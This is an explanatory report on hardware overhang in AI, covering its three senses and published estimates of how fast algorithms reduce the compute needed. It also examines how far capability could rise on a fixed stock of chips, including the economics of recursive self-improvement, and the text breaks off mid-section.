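# Hardware overhang in AI, and whether AI development can be hidden or restricted

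## What hardware overhang means, and how hardware and algorithms combine

Hardware overhang is a term in AI forecasting for a surplus of computing hardware over what AI developers can use, either because the right software does not exist yet or because a rule limits them. The worry is that this surplus could turn into capability suddenly. Chip factories take years to build, but once the chips exist, new software can be copied in minutes and a law can lapse overnight. The term often comes up in debates about pausing or limiting AI development, because a limit that leaves the chips in place may only delay progress, which then comes all at once. The balance between hardware and software also matters for secrecy, since a project that needs a few hundred chips is easier to hide than one that needs a hundred thousand.

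Unfortunately the same words cover at least three different situations, and telling them apart takes some vocabulary.

### Compute, training and inference

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process of correction in which the developer feeds the network examples and the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a file of weights. Anyone who has this file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, so it matters whether a developer keeps the weights private or publishes them, as the makers of open-weight models do.

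Running a trained model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. Each use usually takes far less calculation than training, but the amount has been growing. Developers have found that models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, and those steps require extra calculation every time.

In this report, compute means the amount of calculation. Training compute is the amount used to create a model, and inference compute is the amount used to run it afterwards. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Discussions of large training runs use figures such as 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Some writers also use "compute" to mean the chips themselves or their speed.

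How much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute depends on the algorithms, meaning the methods by which the model learns and processes data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, in either training or inference. Algorithmic progress means needing less compute for the same performance, or equivalently getting better performance from the same compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two simple examples: removing duplicated text from training data taken from the web, and better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. A person can carry such an insight from one company to another in their head.

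### Effective compute

Hardware and algorithms combine by multiplication. If C is the physical compute a developer uses and A is the efficiency of its algorithms relative to some base year, then effective compute is

E = A × C.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the base year, so A = 1 and C = E = 10^25. Two years later it has four times the compute, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, so C = 4 × 10^25, A = 3 and E = 1.2 × 10^26. Someone using the old methods would need twelve times the original compute to match the new model. If a law had frozen C at its original value, E would still have tripled.

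An early version of the idea appears in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which asks how far one would have had to scale up the models of 2012 to reach the abilities of 2018. Its estimate is that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times over those years. Physical compute accounts for a factor of 300,000, which leaves 25 for algorithms, a figure the paper regards as conservative. (For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.)

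The formula is a simplification because it treats A as one number that applies to training runs of every size. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that itself relies on effective compute, gives the counterexample of an innovation that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two for a model with 10^5 parameters (weights) and by a factor of ten for one with 10^15. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes only a minor share of past efficiency gains to methods that work equally well at every scale. It also finds that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is used for comparison. If that is right, A depends partly on C. A developer with little compute would then gain less from the same ideas, and a ceiling on training compute would limit algorithmic gains as well as hardware.

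*GATE* lists other gaps. Some calculations must be done in sequence, so using many chips for a day cannot always replace using fewer chips for a year. Algorithms may also improve faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at reaching new ones. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is a clear example of the first kind of improvement. Bengio and colleagues point out that it spreads advanced abilities quickly but cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

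Tadepalli's model of automated AI research makes a related distinction between efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute yields on tasks AI can already do, while capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Many standard models of research merge the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right. A developer with a large stock of chips can therefore run many copies of a mediocre AI researcher and still lack a good one.

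### Run-time overhang

The labels "run-time", "efficiency" and "pause" overhang are this report's own. The literature uses "hardware overhang", "compute overhang" and "computing overhang" more or less interchangeably for all three.

Run-time overhang is the oldest of the three. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. In that situation, a great many such systems would probably exist as soon as the first one did.

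The reasoning goes back at least to a conference paper by Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. The paper starts from a popular argument of the time, that hardware will soon match the human brain cheaply and that human-level AI will follow within a couple of decades. Critics usually attacked the second step, since having good hardware does not mean knowing how to write the software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the talk, Sandberg asks what would follow if the critics were right. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and machine intelligence had not improved to match. Perhaps progress depended on rare insights that had to come one after another, so that 10,000 researchers could not do in one year what 1,000 do in ten.

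If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while software lags behind. When the last insight arrives, the available machines far exceed what one human-level AI needs, and its owners can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger ones. Salamon (2011) made the same point about speed: there may already be hardware that can run the first human-level AI much faster than human pace. Sandberg concluded that pessimists about software should expect AI to arrive late and suddenly, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival. The post also raises, with doubt, the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) as a precaution.

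In the opposite case, the software arrives before cheap hardware. The first powerful system then runs near the limit of what its builders can afford, on something like a national supercomputer, with little left over for a second copy. AI Impacts expects such systems to be expensive and so rare for a time. Their numbers can grow only as more hardware becomes available, which gives everyone else longer to react.

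Modern AI fits neither picture neatly, because both treat an AI as a program that somebody writes and then runs. Developers now have to train their models, which takes much more hardware than running them. A reader's comment beneath AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* roughly estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips, but that about eight are enough to run it. If so, the training chips could run 1,250 copies. The comment adds that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computation to train but only three times as much to run, so the mismatch grows with scale. A developer could therefore be short of hardware until it finishes training a powerful system, and then have enough to run many copies. The first such systems would be rare only if running them also took a great deal of hardware, which could happen if they needed enormous amounts of calculation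 to work through each problem.

### Efficiency overhang

An efficiency overhang exists when the first AI system to reach some level of ability uses far more compute than it would need with better algorithms that are found soon afterward. This overhang can exist even when all the chips are in use, because the inefficiency is in the algorithms.

This sense belongs to the debate over takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of that debate. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by how hard the system is to improve, and counts a hardware overhang among the things that might make improvement easy. His version concerns spare machines, so it overlaps with the run-time sense. Later writers on takeoff speed looked instead at unused room for improvement in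 the algorithms. One comment on Stein-Perlman's *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on an AI discussion forum, proposes the term "post-AGI compute overhang". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. The term means the gap in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design, found through AI-assisted research and trained with the same compute.

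The LessWrong wiki entry *Computing Overhang* mixes the two senses. It first describes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently, then AGIs that need only a fraction of the available hardware and therefore multiply. Its historical example covers only the first. In 2010, a council of scientific advisers to the US president reported that a standard production-planning problem had become 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms about 43,000.

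Critics of Bostrom's argument doubt that so much room for improvement would remain by the time AI reaches human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that any promising AI would already be running near the peak of available hardware, because researchers would not pass up such an easy gain. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group on the book, argues more generally that people will probably use up every available source of improvement on the way to human-level AI. Another participant replies that the right algorithm might not work at all until it suddenly does, but concedes that this leaves the sudden jump unexplained.

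The objection is strong against idle hardware but weaker against undiscovered algorithms, because a company can buy all the available chips but not algorithms that nobody has discovered. It is therefore difficult to know in advance whether an efficiency overhang exists. That depends on how many large improvements remain and whether the first capable systems speed up the search for them.

### Pause overhang

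The third sense concerns rules. In *Cruxes for overhang*, the size of an overhang is how much more capable leading AI companies could make their systems in a short time, mainly by training with more compute, if they chose to and no rule stopped them. If a law caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP while the largest company has the chips, money and skill for 10^28, the pause overhang is two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.

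A hardware overhang becomes a practical problem only if the restriction ends abruptly or someone evades it. It is disputed how much of the lost ground developers would recover after a pause, since they learn to do large training runs partly by doing slightly smaller ones first.

### The dispute over the word

*Taboo "compute overhang"*, by the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, argues that people should stop using the term or define it every time. Stein-Perlman had seen researchers use several incompatible definitions, and asked some friends what they thought it meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considers this definition useless because arbitrarily good methods could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so the statement means nothing unless it specifies the methods. Decisions depend on how much hardware a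 company is using and how much more it could use, and the world's total supply doesn't determine either. If the field must have one definition, Stein-Perlman would choose how much the largest training runs could quickly grow, which is close to the pause sense.

One commenter disagreed and defended the idea that the world may be one or a few easy insights away from building AGI with far less compute than today's largest training runs. The commenter admitted that this possibility is vague, but said it matters for strategy and needs a name.

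This ambiguity also appears in prominent statements. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that if AGI comes sooner, the takeoff is likely to be slower "due to less of a compute overhang", but he did not define the phrase. The claim is reasonable in the run-time sense, because fewer chips would be available to run an earlier AGI. It is doubtful in the efficiency sense, because an early system built with crude methods and a great deal of compute may leave more room for algorithmic improvement than a later one.

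The same situation can be a large overhang in one sense and not in another. Suppose a company gathers every chip it can obtain, 100,000 of them, and spends three months training the first AI that can do the work of a good engineer. Each copy needs ten chips to run. There is a large overhang in the run-time sense, because the same chips can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends. There isn't one in the pause sense, because no rule is holding the company back and it has no spare chips, so lifting restrictions would not let it train anything much larger in the near future. Nobody can yet say whether there is a large overhang in the efficiency sense.

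## How fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed

The speed at which algorithms improve affects both the size of an efficiency overhang and how long a limit on compute keeps working. In the formula E = A × C, this speed is the growth rate of A. Published estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites the whole range. Some of the spread comes from poor data, and the rest comes from differences in what the estimates measure, so a figure that suits one question can mislead on another.

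### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe A directly, so they compare models from different years and attribute to algorithmic progress any improvement that the growth in compute doesn't explain.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of ability and track the compute needed to reach it. Suppose a model from January 2023 scored 60% on a test after training with 10^24 FLOP, and a model from January 2024 got the same score with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute needed would have fallen by a factor of five in a year.

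The other way is to fix the compute and track ability. This takes the extra step of converting a gain in test scores into a gain in compute. Researchers do this with a scaling curve, which shows how ability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. If a year's improvement at constant compute equals what five times the compute would have produced under the old methods, progress is again fivefold.

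Both methods require each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of its ability. Only the release date is easy to find. Many developers keep training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it, usually as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Few benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can compare the abilities of models released far apart in time, because a benchmark often goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a year or two.

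*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, who worked on several of the estimates, describes two ways of analyzing such data. The simpler one draws a line through the models that reach a given score with the least compute and uses its slope, but each line often has only a handful of points. The more elaborate one fits a statistical model that links compute, ability and time, and it depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

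Experiments avoid some of these problems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes one from outside AI in which researchers ran logic-solving programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so software and hardware had contributed about equally. The equivalent in AI is to train models with old and new methods side by side. This quickly gets expensive, and the published experiments of this kind use very small models.

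### The threefold, sixfold and sixtyfold estimates

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It measures ability by how well a model predicts the next token in standard collections of text. The prediction error, called the loss, follows a fairly regular pattern:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the lowest loss any model can reach. The paper assumes that better methods act like extra parameters and data, and that both effects grow exponentially with time. Fitting the equation to the models gives the two growth rates. Because compute is proportional to N × D, their sum is the growth rate of effective compute.

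The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and preferred the ones that best predicted models left out of the fit. In their chosen version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, close to the two- to sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues give. Tadepalli notes that a similar method gives a halving time of nine months for image recognition. The language-model estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because its data end in 2023 and leave out everything developers do to a model after pre-training.

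Each benchmark is useful for only a short time, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Many models were evaluated on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so old models can be compared with new ones even when they have no benchmark in common.

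They then write capability as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they look at families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. This gives k = 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. In the other direction, a developer whose training compute stayed constant would still gain about 0.3 points a year, which is a little over half the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

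The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation alone would imply a fourfold yearly reduction, and Llama 3.1 alone would imply a twentyfold one. Across all three generations the range is 1 to 50, so the sixfold figure is only a rough central guess.

The highest estimate comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a range of scores on the index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. The slopes range from a twofold to a nearly 30,000-fold reduction in compute per year, and each line is fitted to between two and eight models. The median slope is 16-fold. A weighted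 average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and was better. That fits the sixtyfold trend, but it is only one pair of models, which Scher picked partly because both were unusually efficient. Scher's overall estimate is about twentyfold, lower than the figure in the title.

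The differences matter a good deal in practice. The last column below shows how long it would take, at each rate, for the compute needed to fall a hundredfold.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Range | Months for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 56 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× | 31 |
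| Epoch AI, overall judgement | 10× | 2–50× | 24 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× | 2–200× | 18 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57× | not given | 14 |

### Leading edge and catch-up

Unlike the other two figures, Scher's concerns catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. Progress at the leading edge is the amount by which better algorithms raise the best available capability. That is harder to measure, because it depends on what would have happened if someone had scaled up the old methods instead.

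Catch-up should be faster because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues exclude models that they know to be distilled from stronger ones, because the compute figure for such a model usually omits the compute used to train its teacher. Scher includes them, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones. Both choices seem right, since the two analyses ask different questions. Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

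In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. They found that improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year measured between the periods' midpoints.

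The compute needed fell much more steeply for small models. The smallest model from a major developer to pass a low threshold (15%, after correcting for lucky guesses) needed 50 times less compute than the first model to pass it. Including minor developers raises that factor to nearly 8,000. Meanwhile, the best model's training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, and Mertens and colleagues find that this growth alone can account for all of the improvement in the best score. Algorithmic progress over this period seems to have done more to reduce the compute needed for old capabilities than to create new ones.

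### Which models set the trend

The 8,000-fold figure also illustrates a problem with looking for the model that used the least compute at each level. Even after allowing for release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Part of that gap comes from specialisation, and part may come from errors in the compute estimates. Always choosing the model with the lowest estimate therefore favours specialised models and any whose compute was underestimated.

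The opposite mistake is to start the line from a wasteful model. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Scher's estimate came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers were widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Compared with them, later models of ordinary efficiency would look like great advances.

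Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that this is still a significant drop from removing two models, and preferred the median because it is more robust. The worry does have some basis. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of Scher's thresholds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher agrees that nobody invented a tenfold better algorithm during that week.

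By the end of the exchange, Scher and Shah held similar views. Both thought threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up. Scher forecast that a particular level of performance would need about twenty times less compute a year later, and Shah forecast about thirteen times less, though Shah expected the measured figure to overstate true progress.

The statistical model in *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats all developers at a given date as having equally good algorithms, which is untrue. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the model attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use less compute than others, the estimate is too high. Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that algorithmic progress could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimates.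 Ho, the paper's joint first author, calls this potentially devastating.

### Better data and better training after the first stage

"Algorithmic progress" is a somewhat misleading name for what these studies measure, since much of it may be better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3's developers trained it on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, designed to make it good at what benchmarks test. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, and Millidge suspects that it would easily beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. Benchmarks don't test for that, so gains from better-chosen data show up in the statistics as better algorithms.

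In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model-building recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The oldest dataset contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest contains text that a trained classifier selected as useful from a scrape of the whole web. At the largest size, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

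Changing both together gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate gains. The yearly gain is also about half the usual threefold rate. Patel and Han suggest several reasons, including that their models are too small to benefit from many of the newer methods. They also doubt that careful filtering matters as much at the frontier, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

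*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, reaches a similar view. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. A program called nanochat now matches it for $73, roughly 600 times less. The post roughly estimates that this reduction combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. These are guesses chosen to multiply to the right total, but they show that a large fall in cost does not require dramatic inventions. The post also warns against double counting. When a company buys more chips and then works hard to keep them all busy, an outsider should count the result as either more compute or better software, not both.

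The remaining difference between the estimates is how they treat post-training, which is everything developers do after the first stage of training (pre-training), such as reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers. The 2024 estimate excludes post-training, and the later ones capture part of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the arrival of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps, was comparable to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributes this to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast.

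However, reasoning models use more compute to run, and Scher's method counts only training compute. When a developer uses less training compute but more inference compute, the extra inference offsets part of the apparent saving. Later models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks themselves. Both effects make recent progress look faster than it is. Scher treats the falling cost of running models as a small piece of evidence for a lower figure. One study estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year, with better algorithms alone accounting for about a threefold fall.

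A reasonable working estimate seems to be that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability by roughly ten- to twentyfold a year. For the leading edge, the evidence supports at most about a severalfold reduction a year.

### Methods that pay off only in large runs

All these rates describe algorithmic progress as a function of time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group based mainly at MIT, examines whether much of it depends on scale instead. An eight-month halving time implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the group tried to identify the inventions responsible.

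They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They used a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its activation function (a mathematical step inside each unit), its way of encoding word order, its method for keeping numbers in a workable range, its schedule for making smaller adjustments as training goes on, and its optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights). They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

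The gains also overlapped. Going from an LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017, to a fully modern Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. The group then included figures from other studies for improvements they had not tested: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (in which only part of the network runs for each token), about 3 for data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to only about 76, a small fraction of the 22,000.

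So the group repeated the comparison at different sizes. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million, in two versions. One was modern. The other, the "retro" version, had four of its parts put back to early designs. For each type, the loss above the floor fell as a power of compute:

L − L₀ ∝ C^(−α)

with α = 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The first two are nearly equal, which means that the improvements since 2017 give about the same saving at any size. The LSTM's curve is shallower, so it falls further behind as the runs get bigger. If a Transformer trained with compute C matches an LSTM trained with a larger amount C′, the two exponents imply that

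C′/C ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.5. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 levels of compute gives a 77-fold advantage.

The second method of this kind is a way to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan scaling, influential advice from 2020, put most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The group calculated what a developer would lose by following the older advice, assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct, but did not test this experimentally. The two rules nearly agree at the scales the 2020 study examined and diverge at larger ones.

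For a typical large training run in 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the group estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and all the improvements that work equally well at any size 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total. Tadepalli notes that the remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to growth of only about 9% a year, far below any other measure of efficiency progress.

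This makes the measured rate depend on the starting point. If developers had switched to mixture-of-experts Transformers and then invented nothing more, but kept buying chips, their algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. Under the group's assumptions, their advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay at a factor of two, so a comparison with those would show no progress.

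The experiments ran for three days on eight chips that were already old. Epoch AI objects that the conclusions require extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs, and further for the LSTMs. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. When the group varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, while keeping the curves tied to the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. It is somewhat reassuring that the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. Researchers may also not have found the best settings for large LSTMs, since they stopped trying years ago.

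The explanation also falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and it leaves out post-training and everything after 2023. Epoch AI observes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

But the group may have underestimated scale-dependence in one respect. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimates a 7-fold benefit at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold benefit at 10^20. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too, since a model has to succeed sometimes before a developer can reward its successes, but there is no clean measurement. Data filtering may instead help small models most.

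A large share of past progress in pre-training probably depended on growing compute, though the exact share is very uncertain. This matters for estimating how far capability could rise on a fixed stock of chips.

### What this means for small developers

If the ablation study is right, the headline rates apply to large developers and overstate the gains for everyone else. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the study estimates that a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over the same period. For developers at the frontier, the reduction was a factor of thousands.

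Small developers are also badly placed to find such methods, because without much compute they can have the right idea and be unable to confirm it. A method that matters a great deal at 10^25 FLOP may look useless at 10^18. The Kaplan error probably survived until 2022 partly because it did little harm until training runs were very large, and exposing it took many expensive runs. Other ideas look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 (quoted by Epoch AI).

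But "small" here refers to the size of the training run, not the developer's rank. The Transformer is public, so anyone who can now afford a run of 10^22 FLOP gets its full benefit at that scale. As chips become cheaper, groups with modest budgets will be able to do runs large enough to benefit from today's large-run methods.

Small developers do not have to rely on the kind of progress that the ablation study measured. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold reductions that Mertens and colleagues found came from small models, and Patel and Han's gains from better data appeared in tiny ones. A group that can download a well-filtered dataset and train on a frontier model's outputs may improve at something like Scher's catch-up rate, but a group with only its own data and no stronger model to learn from should expect much slower progress. Part of the catch-up rate comes from compute that a larger developer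 has already used. If a ceiling on training runs stopped the larger developers as well, copying would only reduce the compute needed for existing abilities.

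## How far capability could rise without more hardware

If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, developers could still get more capability from it by moving chips from training models to running them, and by finding better algorithms. The models they run can help look for those algorithms.

### Copies on the training chips

Take a developer whose chips perform 10^26 FLOP during a 100-day training run. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips perform about 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Suppose the finished model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token. That fits a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, since each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition. The chips could then produce

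1.16 × 10^19 / (2 × 10^11) ≈ 58 million tokens a second.

That is enough to run 5.8 million copies at 10 tokens a second, about three times as fast as people talk. The copies can also work around the clock, about four times the hours of a full-time employee.

The real number would be lower, largely because of memory. A chip has to read the model's weights from its memory to produce a token, and this often takes longer than the calculations. Developers reduce this delay by running many copies side by side, so that the chip reads each weight once for all of them. But each copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on. Suppose the developer has 29,000 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and a useful speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second (roughly like Nvidia's H100), and each copy needs 5 gigabytes. The chips have 2.3 million gigabytes of memory in total, enough for about 460,000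 copies. That is less than a tenth of the number their computing speed alone would allow, and it leaves no memory for the weights.

The result also depends heavily on how much compute each token takes and how many tokens each task takes. If a model needs ten times as much compute per token, the same hardware can run a tenth as many copies. If a model has to write 100 tokens of reasoning where a person would need one, 5.8 million copies do the work of 58,000 people at the same speed.

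Running many copies of an AI may not add much beyond speed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, looks at experiments in which many AI agents work on a problem together. Naam finds that more agents get through many problems faster but can solve only slightly harder ones, and that this gain in difficulty may stop altogether. The experiments are few and use far fewer than a million agents, but they fit the earlier point that many mediocre researchers cannot replace a good one.

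AI chips and memory are both scarce in 2026, so a developer can't quickly buy a second set of chips for its new model. Each copy the developer runs takes capacity from training, experiments or paying customers. If memory limits the number of copies, as in the example, a memory shortage matters even to a developer with plenty of processing speed. But the shortage does not remove the run-time overhang, because the chips that trained the model already exist.

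### The feedback loop

The most valuable work for copies of an AI model may be AI research. If they halve the compute needed per token, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If they find a more efficient way to train, the next model will be better. Either advance increases the amount of research done, which may lead to further improvements. If this progress accelerates while hardware stays roughly fixed, it is called a software-only intelligence explosion. This requires research effort to grow faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

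Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a general model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, then A improves at the rate

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers and therefore R. In suitable units R equals A, and the growth rate of A becomes

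(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β)

The returns parameter r is the ratio λ/β. Growth speeds up as the algorithms improve if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

In the simple case where λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the pace of improvement depends heavily on r. The table shows ten doublings of A, roughly a thousandfold improvement, assuming the first takes six months.

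| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 7.2 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | about 510 years |

The pace of progress varies gradually with r near the threshold of 1. At r = 0.9 progress slows, but algorithms still improve a thousandfold in about seven years. Over the first few years, whether r is slightly above or below 1 therefore matters less than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. It matters more whether r is close to 1, and whether it stays there as the easy improvements run out.

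### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of its own research, so researchers estimate r from the past. If progress has been steady, r is approximately

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

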